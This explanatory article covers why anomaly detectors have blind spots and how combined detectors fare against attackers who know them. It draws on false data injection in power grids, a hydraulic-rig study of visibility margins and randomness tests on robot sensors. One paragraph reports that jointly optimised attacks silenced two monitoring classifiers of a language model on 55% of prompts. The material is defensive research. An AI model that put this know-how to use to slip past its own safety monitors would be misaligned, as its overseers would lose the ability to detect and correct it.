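# Combining anomaly detectors that miss different attacks, and how they fare against attackers who know them

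## What is a detector's blind spot, and when are two blind spots disjoint?

An anomaly detector learns what normal data look like and raises an alarm when new data depart from that pattern. Engineers use such detectors on sensors in factories and waterworks, and security staff use them on computer and network logs. They don't need a catalogue of known attacks, so they can in principle catch an attack that nobody has seen before. But they can miss a harmful change that looks normal. People often run several detectors together, hoping that each will catch what the others miss. How well this works depends on how much the detectors' misses overlap, and on whether an attacker is looking for the overlap.

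### One sensor and two detectors

For example, a water tank might have a sensor that reports the level once a minute, and meters on its inlet and outlet. A small program predicts each reading by taking the last reported level, adding what has flowed in since and subtracting what has flowed out. The difference between the reported and predicted levels is the residual. The detector's score is the absolute value of the residual, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold, here 3 cm. If the residuals in normal operation follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1 cm, about 0.27% of normal readings exceed the threshold. This is the false-alarm rate, and it amounts to one false alarm roughly every six hours.

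The same rule can be stated as a threshold on the p-value, which is the probability that normal data would give a score at least as extreme as the one observed. A residual of 2 cm has a p-value of about 0.046 and a residual of 3 cm has one of 0.0027, so "alarm when the residual is above 3 cm" and "alarm when the p-value is below 0.0027" are the same rule. P-values are convenient because they put scores from detectors with different units on a common scale.

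Suppose an attacker can overwrite the reported level, and a report 5 cm too low makes the controller start a pump and overflow the tank. If the report suddenly becomes 5 cm too low, the residual is about 5 cm and the detector raises an alarm. If the error instead grows by 1 mm a minute, the residuals stay at about 1 mm, because each prediction starts from the last reported level, which is already false. After fifty minutes the report is 5 cm too low and the detector has raised no alarm.

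Gradual falsifications of this kind make up the detector's blind spot. Write H for the harmful manipulations within a stated attacker's reach, sᵢ(m) for the score that detector i gives to manipulation m, and tᵢ for its threshold. Then

Bᵢ = { m in H : sᵢ(m) ≤ tᵢ }.

If the system raises an alarm whenever any detector fires (the simplest of several fusion rules), the attacker gets through only with a manipulation that every detector misses, meaning one in the intersection B₁ ∩ B₂ ∩ … ∩ Bₖ. Such a manipulation is a joint evasion. The blind spots are disjoint when this intersection is empty. With three or more detectors, any two may still share misses, as long as no manipulation escapes them all. Detectors whose misses overlap little are complementary, and disjointness is the extreme case.

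A second detector could compare the tank's reported level with a pressure gauge every ten minutes and raise an alarm when the two differ by more than 2 cm. It would catch the slow falsification at the thirtieth minute, well before the harm. It would miss a sudden jump that comes and goes between two comparisons, but the first detector would catch that. But both would miss an attacker who, between two comparisons, reports a level 2.5 cm too low, then 5 cm, then 2.5 cm, and then the true level, all within four minutes. No step exceeds 3 cm, and the reported level is correct again by the next comparison.

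If we ignore measurement noise, the first detector's threshold would have to be under 0.6 cm to make the blind spots disjoint. An attacker who can shift the error by at most s cm a minute, and who must be within 2 cm of the truth at each comparison, can reach an error of 2 + 5s cm halfway between comparisons. The blind spots are disjoint only if that error stays below 5 cm. With a threshold of 0.6 cm, however, the detector would raise a false alarm on about 55% of normal readings. The original thresholds are enough against a weaker attacker who can falsify only a single reading between comparisons, since a lone error of 5 cm must show up as a jump. Against a stronger attacker who can also write to the pressure gauge, even slow falsification works again. A claim of disjointness therefore means little without the thresholds, the attacker's budget (how much they may change) and the manipulations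 it covers.

### A test list is not the set of feasible attacks

Two detectors have disjoint blind spots when no feasible attack evades both. Testing them on a list of attacks can't establish this, even if they catch the whole list between them. Suppose that a list holds 100 attacks, that each detector catches 80, and that the 20 missed by one are all caught by the other. Detectors that missed attacks independently would both miss about four. If future attacks came at random from the same source as the list, a tester could say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of them would evade both detectors. But an attacker has no reason to draw from that source, and will look for an attack outside the list that evades both.

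*Trinetra.Q* (2026), a study of attacks on the error correction of quantum computers, claims more than its test supports. The test was careful in some ways, since the simulated attacker had full knowledge of the detectors and the check for harm did not depend on them. The attacker tried 60 policies, which varied the pattern, rate and target of the tampering. None raised the computer's error rate while keeping all the monitored statistics within their normal range. The study concludes that the design "forecloses evasion", but the result only shows that those 60 policies failed. The same analysis reports that only 1.7% of error-causing inputs lead to errors that the decoder makes with high confidence, and counts this as structural robustness. That is reassuring if inputs arrive at random, but an attacker who can choose the input can pick from that 1.7%, so the blind spot is not empty.

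A detector can flag most random corruptions and still miss changes that an attacker chooses deliberately. *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* (2026) audited a detector for a hydraulic system that had a false-alarm rate of 3.18% and flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single sensor channel. The audit then paired downstream tasks with sets of one to four channels that an attacker might control. In 64.7% of these pairs, the detector was blind to first order, meaning that some small change to the channels would alter the task's result while leaving the detector's residual unchanged to a first approximation. This is compatible with the high detection rate because random corruption rarely points in the one direction that the detector misses.

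So far a detector has either fired on a manipulation or stayed silent. In practice noise makes the outcome partly random, and each attack x has some probability a(x) of slipping past detector A and b(x) of slipping past detector B. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, brought to intrusion detection a formula from research on software reliability. If the two detectors miss independently on any given attack, and attacks arrive with probabilities P(x), then

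P(both miss) = Σ P(x) a(x) b(x) = (average of a) × (average of b) + cov(a, b).

The covariance is positive when the attacks that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. They report that in some experiments with diverse software, this term was much larger than the product before it. They also point out that a designer can hope for something better than independence. In the best pair, each detector catches every attack the other misses, so the covariance is negative and the joint miss probability is zero.

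The formula still averages over a mix of attacks, and Littlewood and Strigini note that attackers control this mix. Suppose 45% of past attacks are of a first kind, which A misses 40% of the time and B never misses. Another 45% are of a second kind, which B misses 40% of the time and A never misses. The remaining 10% are of a third kind, which each detector misses 90% of the time. Each detector then misses 27% of attacks on average. The product of these averages is 7.3% and the true joint miss rate is 8.1%, so assuming independence introduces little error for this mix. But an attacker who uses only the third kind gets past both detectors 81% of the time.

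Against an attacker who chooses which attack to use, the relevant figure is the largest joint miss probability over all attacks within reach. Two random detectors have disjoint blind spots if this maximum stays below a small stated level. Littlewood and Strigini advise measuring detectors by category of attack instead of by one overall average, which partly addresses the problem. Within a category, the joint miss rate cannot exceed the smaller of the two detectors' own miss rates, whether or not the detectors are independent. But a category's miss rate is still an average, so an attacker can look within the category for attacks that are missed more often.

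### What the attacker knows

An attacker's reach determines the blind spots, and whether the attacker finds their overlap depends on what they know about the detectors. An attacker who ignores the defence uses whatever manipulation is at hand, so average miss rates describe the outcome fairly well. An adaptive attacker knows of the defence and designs the manipulation to pass it. The best-informed are white-box attackers, who have the detectors' full specification, parameters and thresholds, and can compute every score before changing any data. Other adaptive attackers have only a substitute model. They train their own detector on similar data and find a manipulation that passes it, hoping that it will also pass the real detector.

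These differences can matter more than the size of the manipulation. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) tested detectors for data hidden in embeddings, the lists of numbers that software uses to represent the meaning of a text. It scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a manipulated item as more suspicious than a clean one. One detector scored a perfect 1 against random noise at a fixed budget. An adaptive attacker with the same budget drove the scores of that detector and a second one to zero, meaning that both ranked the manipulated items as less suspicious than the clean ones.

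An attacker who knows both detectors may find inputs that both miss, even if attacks on one rarely fool the other. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), attacks aimed at one monitoring model fooled a second, related one in only 2 of 28 eligible cases, but attacks optimised against the two together silenced both on 55% of prompts. A low transfer rate therefore offers some protection against an attacker with a poor substitute for the detectors, but it is weak evidence that their blind spots are disjoint.

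If the detectors' blind spots are disjoint, knowing them doesn't help an attacker, because no attack evades every detector. *N-Variant Systems* describes an older version of this idea from software security, a framework that runs several differently built variants of a program on the same input and monitors them for divergence. If the variants have "disjoint exploitation sets", no single input can compromise them all, so the defence doesn't rely on secrets.

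### Mapping what a detector can see

Work on intrusion detection in the early 2000s did much to make researchers ask where a detector is blind, as well as how often it is right. In *Analyzing and Improving Performance of a Class of Anomaly-based Intrusion Detectors*, Li and Das (2004) counted stide among the most successful detectors proposed until then. Stide monitors the system calls that a program makes to the operating system. It slides a fixed-length window over records of normal behaviour and stores every sequence it finds. In use, it flags any sequence that is not in the store. Its developers at the University of New Mexico had found that the window had to be at least six calls long to detect something in every attack they had recorded, but nobody could explain why the minimum was six.

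In *Why 6?*, Tan and Maxion (2002) tested detectors for blind spots using synthetic anomalies called minimal foreign sequences. A minimal foreign sequence never occurs in the training data, although all its shorter parts do. Tan and Maxion generated a training stream of a million symbols, built minimal foreign sequences of lengths 2 to 9 from rare parts (parts making up at most 0.5% of the training data), and inserted one into each of eight otherwise ordinary test streams. They then ran stide, with windows of 2 to 15 symbols, and a Markov detector, which scores each symbol by its probability given the ones before it. They called a detector blind if its response was zero wherever its window overlapped the inserted sequence, true if it gave the maximum response at least once, and equivocal if its strongest response was in between. To compare the two detectors, they set the Markov detector's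 threshold at the maximum, so equivocal responses did not count as detections.

Stide detected a sequence only if its window was at least as long as the sequence. With a shorter window, it could check only parts of the sequence, all of which were in its store. This left stide blind in 28 of the 112 combinations of window and sequence length, while the Markov detector was blind in none. Stide's limit also explains the magic number, six. Of the eleven attack traces in the New Mexico data that Tan and Maxion list, ten contained a minimal foreign sequence of length two. The other contained only one minimal foreign sequence, which was six calls long (fork, connect, close, close, connect, open), so stide needed a window of at least six to detect all eleven. Without that trace, a window of two would have been enough.

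People who combined detectors assumed that different algorithms detect different anomalies. In *Constructing Multi-Layered Boundary to Defend Against Intrusive Anomalies*, Zhang and Shen (2005) gave as their first reason for coordinating four detectors, including stide, that different detectors have "different detection coverage and blind spots". In *The Effects of Algorithmic Diversity on Anomaly Detector Performance*, Tan and Maxion (2005) objected that no study had measured the effect of such diversity among anomaly detectors, and they tested it experimentally.

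The 2002 maps show why the assumption needs measuring. Stide and the Markov detector work on different principles and have different blind spots, but on the anomalies in that experiment, the pair detects exactly what the Markov detector detects alone. The Markov detector's blind spot is empty there, so the two blind spots are formally disjoint even though adding stide detects nothing more. This doesn't make stide redundant in general. Tan and Maxion chose rare parts for the anomalies because they expected the Markov detector to respond to rarity, and other anomalies might produce a different map.

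The length of six is also a small example of the trap with test lists. It was the right setting for the attacks that the New Mexico group happened to record, but nobody could have found it from normal data, which contain no foreign sequences. Tan and Maxion also pointed out that nobody had shown that the foreign sequences in those traces came from the attacks, and that the decisive one might merely reflect too little training data. They then asked whether someone who knew the detector and its store of normal sequences could alter an attack so that it left only normal sequences, or only foreign ones longer than the window. Their preliminary results indicated that this was possible against detectors like stide.

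## Why does every statistical test have blind spots?

A statistical test reduces a large set of data to a few numbers and uses only those numbers, so it cannot detect a change in the data that leaves them the same. Suppose three gauges measure the level of the same water tank, and a detector raises an alarm when any gauge differs too much from the average of the three. It raises an alarm if one gauge reads 5 cm too low, but not if all three do, because they still agree with one another. The three readings contain three independent numbers, but their differences from the average contain only two, because the differences always add up to zero. The detector discards the third number, the average level, which is the one the pump controller needs.

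### False data injection

The best-known example comes from power grids. A control centre receives readings from hundreds or thousands of meters and uses them to estimate the state of the grid, which in the simplest model is the voltage angle at each bus (a junction where lines meet). If there are m readings and n state variables, the model is

z = Hx + e,

where z is the list of readings, x is the state, e is measurement noise, and H is a matrix that depends on the grid's layout and the properties of its lines. The software chooses the state that fits the readings best, x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives accurate meters more weight. It then computes the residual z − Hx̂ and raises an alarm if its length exceeds a threshold. Engineers designed this check to find bad readings, including several that are wrong at once.

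Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows H can pass the check by adding a = Hc to the readings, for any list of numbers c. The proof takes two lines:

new estimate = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c

new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The estimate is now wrong by c, but the residual hasn't changed. The check only tests whether the readings fit some possible state, and the false readings are what the grid would produce if its state were x + c. The three gauges are the smallest case, with one state variable and an H that is a column of three ones.

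The attacker needs control of a suitable set of meters. The residual contains only m − n independent numbers, so an attacker who controls more than m − n meters can always find an attack of this kind. In a standard test grid with 300 buses and 1,122 readings, that is more than 822 meters. But a well-chosen set can be far smaller. In each of the five test grids that Liu and colleagues simulated, four meters were enough to introduce some error, because a meter's reading depends only on the state of nearby buses. Introducing a chosen error in one particular state variable of the 300-bus grid took at most 27 meters. Meters picked at random are much less useful. An attacker who controlled a random 30% of the meters could find an attack about 60% of the time in the 300-bus grid and 10% of the time in a 118-bus grid.

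These figures assume an attacker who knows the current H, which changes with maintenance and outages, and who can alter readings from meters that are often in guarded substations. They also come from simulations that use a linear approximation of the grid. In a real grid, the readings depend on the state through a nonlinear function h(x). *Limits of Residual-Based Detection for Physically Consistent False Data Injection* (Xiao and Weng, 2026) shows that the blind spot remains in this case. The possible noise-free readings form a curved surface, and the residual measures how far the actual readings lie from it. An attacker who moves the readings along the surface leaves that distance unchanged. The same applies to detectors that learn the surface from data, such as those based on autoencoders. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses the readings and then reconstructs them, and the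 detector raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor.

Xiao and Weng also argue that the attacker doesn't need to know h, since past readings reveal the shape of the surface. But a network that learns from those readings can still produce impossible ones. Suppose all genuine readings are squares, and so never negative, and an autoencoder compresses a reading by taking its cube root and reconstructs it by cubing. It reproduces every genuine reading perfectly, but an attacker who shifts the compressed value below zero gets a negative reading, which no state of the system can produce. Xiao and Weng therefore build the general form of the power-flow equations into the attacker's network to keep its output close to the surface.

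A detector that keeps more numbers can have a smaller blind spot, but it must still accept the readings of every normal state. So an attacker can report one normal state while the grid is in another. Tests on a time series, which the next section covers, can sometimes catch the switch between the two.

### How visible must a harmful change be?

An attack can leave some evidence and still go undetected, because noise makes the residual fluctuate and the threshold has to leave some slack for that. Liu and colleagues showed that an attacker with too few meters for an exact match can use this slack to introduce a limited error. It therefore helps to assess a detector by how much evidence an attacker must leave to do a given amount of harm.

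The hydraulic study from the previous section, *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors* by Chebolu and colleagues, proposes a measure of this. The visibility margin, Γ, is the least detector evidence that a manipulation must produce per unit of harm to the downstream task, meaning the prediction or decision that uses the data. Its ingredients are:

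- b, the list of the attacker's controls, for example an offset added to each of two sensors.
- J, the detector's Jacobian. It has a row for each number in the residual and a column for each control, and each entry gives the change in that number per unit of that control. A small manipulation b changes the residual by Jb.
- u, the task gradient, which gives the harm per unit of each control. A small manipulation b does harm uᵀb.
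- Ω, the covariance matrix of the residual's noise. It puts the evidence in units of noise, so that a change of 2 in a number whose noise has a standard deviation of 2 counts as 1.
- A = JᵀΩ⁻¹J, the information matrix. The squared evidence that b produces is bᵀAb.

The margin is the smallest evidence among all manipulations that do one unit of harm. Some manipulations may have Jb = 0, and these form the kernel of J, the detector's blind directions. If any of them does harm, the attacker can use it and Γ = 0. Otherwise

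Γ² = 1/(uᵀA†u).

Here A† is the pseudoinverse of A, which inverts A in the directions the detector responds to and gives zero in the others. The formula follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, (uᵀb)² ≤ (uᵀA†u)(bᵀAb). If the harm uᵀb is 1, the squared evidence bᵀAb is at least 1/(uᵀA†u). The manipulation b = A†u/(uᵀA†u) reaches this minimum, so the calculation also produces the attack.

The power-grid attack fits this scheme. *Graph-Theoretic Framework for Unified Analysis of Observability and Data Injection Attacks* (2018) writes the residual as (I − S)z, where S is the matrix that turns the actual readings z into fitted ones. If the attacker controls every meter, J is I − S, the blind directions are exactly the changes of the form Hc, and the margin is zero for any task that depends on the estimated state. If the attacker controls too few meters to make such a change, the largest error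 they can introduce into a single state variable is the available slack divided by the margin.

The margin depends on u as well as J, so one detector can protect one task and leave another exposed. Suppose a detector's residual has two numbers. The first changes by 1 per unit of the first control, and the second changes by only 0.01 per unit of the second control. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, a task that depends only on the first control has a margin of 1, and a task that depends only on the second control has a margin of 0.01.

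Chebolu and colleagues found larger differences on the hydraulic rig. They computed the margin for an attacker who controls one temperature channel and one vibration channel, on four tasks that each predict the condition of one component. The margin was 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ for the cooler and 3.7 × 10⁻⁷ for the accumulator, a vessel that stores fluid under pressure. The attacks designed for each task moved the accumulator prediction by 0.13 standardised units and the cooler prediction by 0.0008. The detector and the channels were the same for every task, so no score for the detector alone could have revealed the difference.

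### What a second detector adds

When a second detector checks the same data, a manipulation b is invisible to both only if J₁b = 0 and J₂b = 0, so the common blind directions are the intersection of the two kernels. If the noise in the two residuals is independent, the squared evidence adds up and the combined information matrix is A₁ + A₂, so adding the second detector can never lower the margin. If the noise is correlated, the matrices don't simply add, but the common blind directions stay the same.

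Counting gives a quick check of whether two detectors can be enough. If the attacker controls more variables than the two residuals have independent values in total, some nonzero manipulation leaves both residuals unchanged. That manipulation is harmful only if it affects the task's result.

Chebolu and colleagues give an example of predicting crop yield from five sources of data on Indian farming. An attacker could control any of 31 combinations of the sources, and a linear detector had harmful blind directions in six of them. A direct check on the fertiliser figures reduced the six to two, and a check on acreage removed all of them.

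But removing the common blind directions isn't enough, as an example with two controls shows. Suppose each control does one unit of harm per unit of change, so u = (1, 1), and all noise is independent with standard deviation 1, so Ω = I. The first detector responds only to the first control, so J₁ = (1, 0). Alone, it has a margin of zero, because the attacker can change the second control without affecting it. If the second detector responds only to the second control, so J₂ = (0, 1), then A₁ + A₂ is the identity matrix, uᵀA⁻¹u = 2, and the combined margin is 1/√2, or about 0.71.

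Now let the second detector have J₂ = (1, 0.1) instead. It responds mainly to the control that the first detector already covers. Its blind direction is (−0.1, 1) and the first detector's is (0, 1), so the two still have no blind direction in common. The combined matrix is

A₁ + A₂ = [2, 0.1; 0.1, 0.01],

where the semicolon separates the rows. This gives uᵀA⁻¹u = 1 − 20 + 200 = 181 and a margin of 1/√181, or about 0.074. For the same harm, the attacker has to leave less than a ninth as much evidence. The cheapest attack moves the second control by 1.05 and the first by −0.05, which changes each residual by only about 0.05.

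The two pairs also differ once the detectors have alarm thresholds. Suppose that each detector raises an alarm when its residual exceeds 3 in absolute value, and ignore the noise. Against the first pair, the attacker can do at most 6 units of harm unnoticed, by moving both controls by 3. Against the second pair, they can do 57 units by moving the first control by −3 and the second by 60. If only manipulations that do at least 10 units of harm count as harmful, the first pair's blind spots are disjoint and the second pair's overlap, although neither pair shares a blind direction. Two detectors can therefore give almost no protection if their blind directions are different but nearly parallel.

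Power engineers met the same problem with moving target defence. A grid operator can use devices on the lines to change the lines' electrical properties, which replaces H with a new matrix H′. An attack computed from the old matrix is then sure to pass the check based on the new one only if it lies in the column spaces of both, meaning that it equals Hc for some c and H′c′ for some c′. *Analysis of Moving Target Defense Against False Data Injection Attacks* (2019) calculates the size of this overlap. When the two matrices together have rank 2n, the column spaces meet only at zero and no stealthy attack remains.

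This rank condition ignores noise. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of Moving-Target Defense in Power Grids* (2018) suggested using the smallest angle between the two column spaces as a guide, and expected detection to be best when the spaces are at right angles. *Robust Moving Target Defence Against False Data Injection Attacks in Power Grids* (2021) proved that this angle determines the worst case in a linearised model. The smallest squared evidence that an attack of size a, in units of noise, can leave is a² sin²θ, where θ is the smallest angle. In the example with two controls, the blind directions of the second pair are 5.7 degrees apart, so sin²θ is about 0.01.

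Xu and colleagues then simulated a six-bus grid with a false-alarm rate of 5%. Defences designed only to satisfy the rank condition detected the worst-case attack about 5% of the time on average, little better than chance. A defence that made the angle as large as the devices allowed did much better. Its main advantage was against the worst-case attack, but it also beat the rank-based designs on random attacks by 10% to 45%, depending on the attack's size.

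Some grids can't satisfy even the rank condition. In the model that Xu and colleagues use, a grid needs at least twice as many lines as buses (not counting one reference bus), by the same counting argument. With fewer lines, some attacks remain invisible whatever line settings the operator chooses. The operator can then only make it hard for an attacker to find those attacks by chance, and this works only while the attacker doesn't know the new settings.

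### Testing the margin on a hydraulic rig

The main experiment of Chebolu and colleagues used public recordings of 2,205 working cycles from a laboratory hydraulic rig. The rig has 17 sensor channels, and five summaries of each (the mean, standard deviation, root mean square, minimum and maximum) give 85 features per cycle. Models use these features to predict the condition of the cooler, valve, pump and accumulator. The detector finds the directions in which normal data vary least and raises an alarm when a cycle lies too far out along them. Its main version used eight directions, so its residual had eight numbers. The simulated attacker could scale and shift the signal on each compromised channel, giving it two controls per channel. The experimenters recomputed the summaries from the altered signal, so the attacker couldn't edit them separately.

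The detector with a residual of eight numbers flagged 82.8% of random corruptions of a single channel, but it was blind to first order in 64.7% of pairs of a task and a set of one to four channels. With a residual of four numbers or fewer, it was blind in at least 98.9% of pairs. This is because most of the sets had three or four channels and therefore six or eight controls, and a blind direction must exist when there are more controls than numbers. With eight numbers, no set had more controls than numbers, so the 64.7% must come from how those particular numbers respond to the channels. When the detector used all 85 numbers, it was not blind in any pair.

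The experimenters then compared several kinds of manipulation under the same size limits and on the same channels. They chose sets of one or two channels in which the detector had no exact blind direction, so every manipulation left some evidence. They looked for one harm, false reassurance, in which a manipulation changes a correct prediction to show a component as healthier than it is.

Random manipulations set off the alarm in about 96% of cases. So did nearly all manipulations that simply followed the task gradient, which cause the most errors but take no account of the detector. A generic stealthy manipulation follows the direction to which the detector responds least, whatever that does to the task. It set off the alarm in 36.5% of cases and caused false reassurance in 5.1% to 7.3%, depending on how the experimenters split the data. A task-directed manipulation, computed from the formula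 for the margin, caused false reassurance in 11.9% to 16.9% of cases but also set off the alarm more often, in 49.2%. (The alarm figures are medians over five splits.)

Aiming the manipulation at the task more than doubled the errors, but the detector also caught more of the attempts, which offset some of the gain. The task-directed manipulation caused more undetected errors on four of the five splits, mainly when the size limit was small. With larger limits, both kinds of manipulation set off more alarms and the difference disappeared.

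The attacker didn't need the exact models. Chebolu and colleagues computed attacks on substitutes that had the same architecture but were trained on 10% to 100% of the data or from a different starting point. The median harm to the real task ranged from 0.058 to 0.156 in standardised units, compared with 0.155 when the attacker had full knowledge. The predicted change in the real detector's residual remained tiny.

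They also tested two detectors based on neural networks, GDN and TranAD, which learn how the channels normally relate to one another and change over time. Neither had an exact blind direction in any of the 128 combinations of channels and tasks. But on the split they examined most closely, GDN's margins ran from 0.0029 to 1,138 and TranAD's from 0.010 to 3,112, so some manipulations were far easier to hide than others. On every split, lower margins tended to go with more undetected errors (rank correlations between −0.23 and −0.68). Generic stealthy manipulations exposed 12 vulnerable combinations in GDN and 19 in TranAD on the most closely examined split, while task-directed ones exposed at least 24 in each detector on every split.

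### Choosing what to check first

Computing a margin takes about 85 microseconds, around a seventieth of the time needed to search for an attack numerically. A defender with many channels and tasks could therefore compute all the margins and investigate the lowest first. To test this, Chebolu and colleagues set aside 680 cases, each a combination of channels, a task and a recorded cycle. They searched each case for actual attacks and found undetected false reassurance in 94. The table shows the median number of these failures, over the five splits, that a defender would find with a given number of checks.

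| Order of checking | 10 checks | 25 checks | 50 checks | 100 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Closest to the alarm threshold first | 2 | 3 | 4 | 13 |
| Largest task gradient first | 4 | 8 | 13 | 16 |
| Lowest visibility margin first | 4 | 9 | 13 | 15 |

Ranking by the margin clearly beats random order and ranking by distance to the alarm threshold when checks are scarce. But it does no better than ranking by the length of the task gradient, a simpler score that measures how strongly the task responds to the attacker's controls and doesn't depend on the detector. The two rankings are identical if the detector responds equally to every direction. On this rig, a defender who only wanted to know where to look first could have used the gradient length instead. Unlike the gradient length, the margin also shows which manipulations the detector covers poorly, and so where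 another check would help.

The theory behind the margin uses J and u, which are derivatives at a single operating point, so it describes small manipulations well. On the crop data, for a task change of 0.01, the evidence per unit of harm found by numerical search differed from the margin by a median of 5.1%. Larger manipulations can behave differently because the detector and the task model are nonlinear. A low margin may also be useless to an attacker if the harmful direction requires larger changes than they can make. On the hydraulic rig, the rank correlation between margin and harm over all operating states and attacks was only −0.075. Chebolu and colleagues therefore use the margin to choose cases, not as a probability of failure, and count a failure only when an actual manipulation gets past the full detector and causes the error.

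## How can three simple tests cover each other on one sensor?

A detector that checks one reading at a time can't use the order of the readings or detect small errors that all point the same way. In *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks*, Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo (2020) added tests for both to an ordinary alarm threshold on a robot's sensors. They were concerned with hijacking, in which an attacker steers a vehicle off course by slightly falsifying readings over a long time. They cite a demonstration in which false GPS signals slowly drew a yacht away from its route.

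The monitor works on the residuals of a single sensor, which are the differences between its readings and those predicted by a Kalman filter. The filter predicts each reading from a model of the vehicle, then corrects its estimate of the vehicle's state by a fraction of the residual. If the model is right and nobody interferes, the residuals scatter symmetrically around zero and each is independent of the one before. An attacker who pushes the vehicle in one direction has to disturb this pattern in some way.

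### Three tests on 25 residuals

The magnitude test compares a single residual with a threshold, as in the water-tank example. For a false-alarm rate of 5%, the threshold is 1.96σ, where σ is the standard deviation of normal residuals.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test checks whether recent residuals are symmetric about zero. It takes the last n residuals and ranks them by size, ignoring their signs, from 1 for the smallest to n for the largest. It then adds up the ranks of the positive residuals and, separately, those of the negative ones. In normal operation the residual at each rank is equally likely to be positive or negative, so rank r contributes r/2 to the expected value of either sum and r²/4 to its variance. Adding these up over all ranks gives

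mean = n(n + 1)/4, variance = n(n + 1)(2n + 1)/24.

For a window of 25 residuals, the mean is 162.5 and the standard deviation is 37.2. The test converts the smaller of the two sums into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it differs from the mean. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test raises an alarm when the z-score is below −1.96, which happens when the smaller sum is 89 or less.

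If an attacker shifts the readings so that all 25 residuals are positive but below 1.96σ, the magnitude test raises no alarm. The Wilcoxon test does, because the negative ranks add up to 0, which gives a z-score of −4.4. Without an attack, all 25 residuals would share one sign only about once in 17 million windows.

The runs test checks whether the order of the residuals looks random. It notes whether each residual is higher or lower than the one before and counts the runs, which are unbroken series of rises or of falls. The sequence 1, 3, 4, 2, 5 has three runs: two rises, one fall and one rise. Too few runs mean that the residuals drift in long stretches, and too many mean that they zigzag. A run ends wherever a residual is higher or lower than both its neighbours, and for random values this happens with probability 2/3. A window of n residuals has n − 2 places where it can happen, so

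mean = 1 + 2(n − 2)/3 = (2n − 1)/3, variance = (16n − 29)/90.

Bonczek and colleagues set n in these formulas to the number of differences between residuals, not the number of residuals. For a window of 25 residuals, n is then 24, which gives an expected 15.7 runs with a standard deviation of 1.99. The textbook version uses n = 25, which gives an expected 16.3 runs.

If the attacker makes the residuals alternate between +a and −a, every residual is higher or lower than both its neighbours. The window therefore has 24 runs, the z-score is 4.2 (3.8 in the textbook version), and the runs test fires. The Wilcoxon test does not fire, because all the residuals have the same size and share the average rank of 13. The ranks of the 13 positive ones add up to 169 and those of the 12 negative ones to 156, which gives a z-score of about −0.2. The magnitude test also misses this attack if a is below its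 threshold.

The runs test can't detect the same amount being added to every residual, because it uses only the differences between them. Both randomness tests also tend to miss a single large spike, which the magnitude test catches at once. Changing one residual moves a rank sum by at most 25, which is less than one standard deviation, and the number of runs by at most two.

### An attacker who knows all three tests

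These examples show that the tests complement one another, but the alternating attack does little harm because its pushes in opposite directions nearly cancel. A capable attacker would look for the largest one-sided push that passes all three tests. Bonczek and colleagues worked out this push for a white-box attacker who can also read the true measurement before replacing it. This attacker can cancel the natural noise and set each residual to any chosen value.

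If the magnitude test is the only defence, the attacker sets every residual at the threshold t. With the Wilcoxon test added, they need some negative residuals too. Their best choice is to hold as many residuals as possible at the threshold and make the rest very slightly negative. These negative residuals barely push the vehicle back, but they have the lowest ranks, so the attacker needs many of them to balance the rank sums.

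With a window of 25 and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the negative ranks must add up to at least 90. Ranks 1 to 13 add up to 91, so the attacker needs 13 slightly negative residuals and can hold the other 12 (48%) at the threshold. By the same calculation, the attacker can hold 37% at the threshold with a window of 100. Bonczek and colleagues proved that this share falls towards 1 − √2/2 (about 29.3%) as the window grows, whatever the false-alarm rate.

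The runs test hardly affects this limit. It constrains only the order of the residuals, and the attacker can mix large and small ones until the number of runs looks normal. The attacker also has to add tiny random amounts to the residuals, because the monitor raises an alarm when two in a row are equal, which almost never happens with natural noise.

The average residual, r̄, determines how far the vehicle ends up from where it should be. In the linear model that Bonczek and colleagues use, the expected deviation settles at

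(I − A − BK)⁻¹ BK (I − A)⁻¹ L r̄.

Here A describes how the state carries over from one step to the next, B the effect of the controls, K the controller's response to the estimated state, and L how strongly the filter corrects its estimate after a residual. The attacker can change only r̄. The randomness tests reduce it from t to 0.37t for a window of 100, and the deviation shrinks in the same proportion.

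For example, suppose a system has a single state, with A = 0.9, BK = −0.4, L = 0.5 and a threshold of 2. An attacker who holds every residual at 2 drives the true state 8 units from its target, while the filter's estimate is only 2 units away. With the Wilcoxon test and a window of 100, the attacker can drive the true state only about 3 units away. Even so, the blind spots are disjoint only if a deviation of 3 units does no harm.

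The limit also holds only if the system's own dynamics make errors die out. If they amplify errors, a one-sided attack can make the expected deviation grow without bound, and the randomness tests only slow that growth.

### Results in simulation and on a ground vehicle

Bonczek and colleagues simulated attacks on the speed sensor of a wheeled robot, using a window of 100 residuals. Their first attack moved the residuals off centre and reduced their spread. The second repeated a pattern of three rises and a fall. They chose both attacks to avoid setting off extra alarms in the magnitude test or in a cumulative-sum (CUSUM) detector, which adds up the sizes of residuals over time. The table shows how often each test raised an alarm at a target false-alarm rate of 5%.

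| | Wilcoxon | Runs | Magnitude | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 3.9% | 4.9% | 5.2% | 3.4% |
| Off-centre residuals | 99.8% | 5.1% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| Repeating pattern | 3.8% | 100% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

Each of the first two attacks set off exactly one of the randomness tests. In another simulation, a third attack passed both randomness tests but set off the CUSUM detector, so all three tests were needed to detect the three attacks. However, none of these was the worst-case attack, so the result for an attacker who knows all the tests depends on the calculation.

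Window length matters too. The pattern of three rises and a fall produces about 50 runs in a window of 100, nearly four standard deviations below the expected number. In a window of 25, it produces 12 or 13 runs against an expected 15.7, which is too close for a reliable alarm. But a longer window reacts more slowly. The simulated robot took 20 readings a second, so 100 readings cover five seconds.

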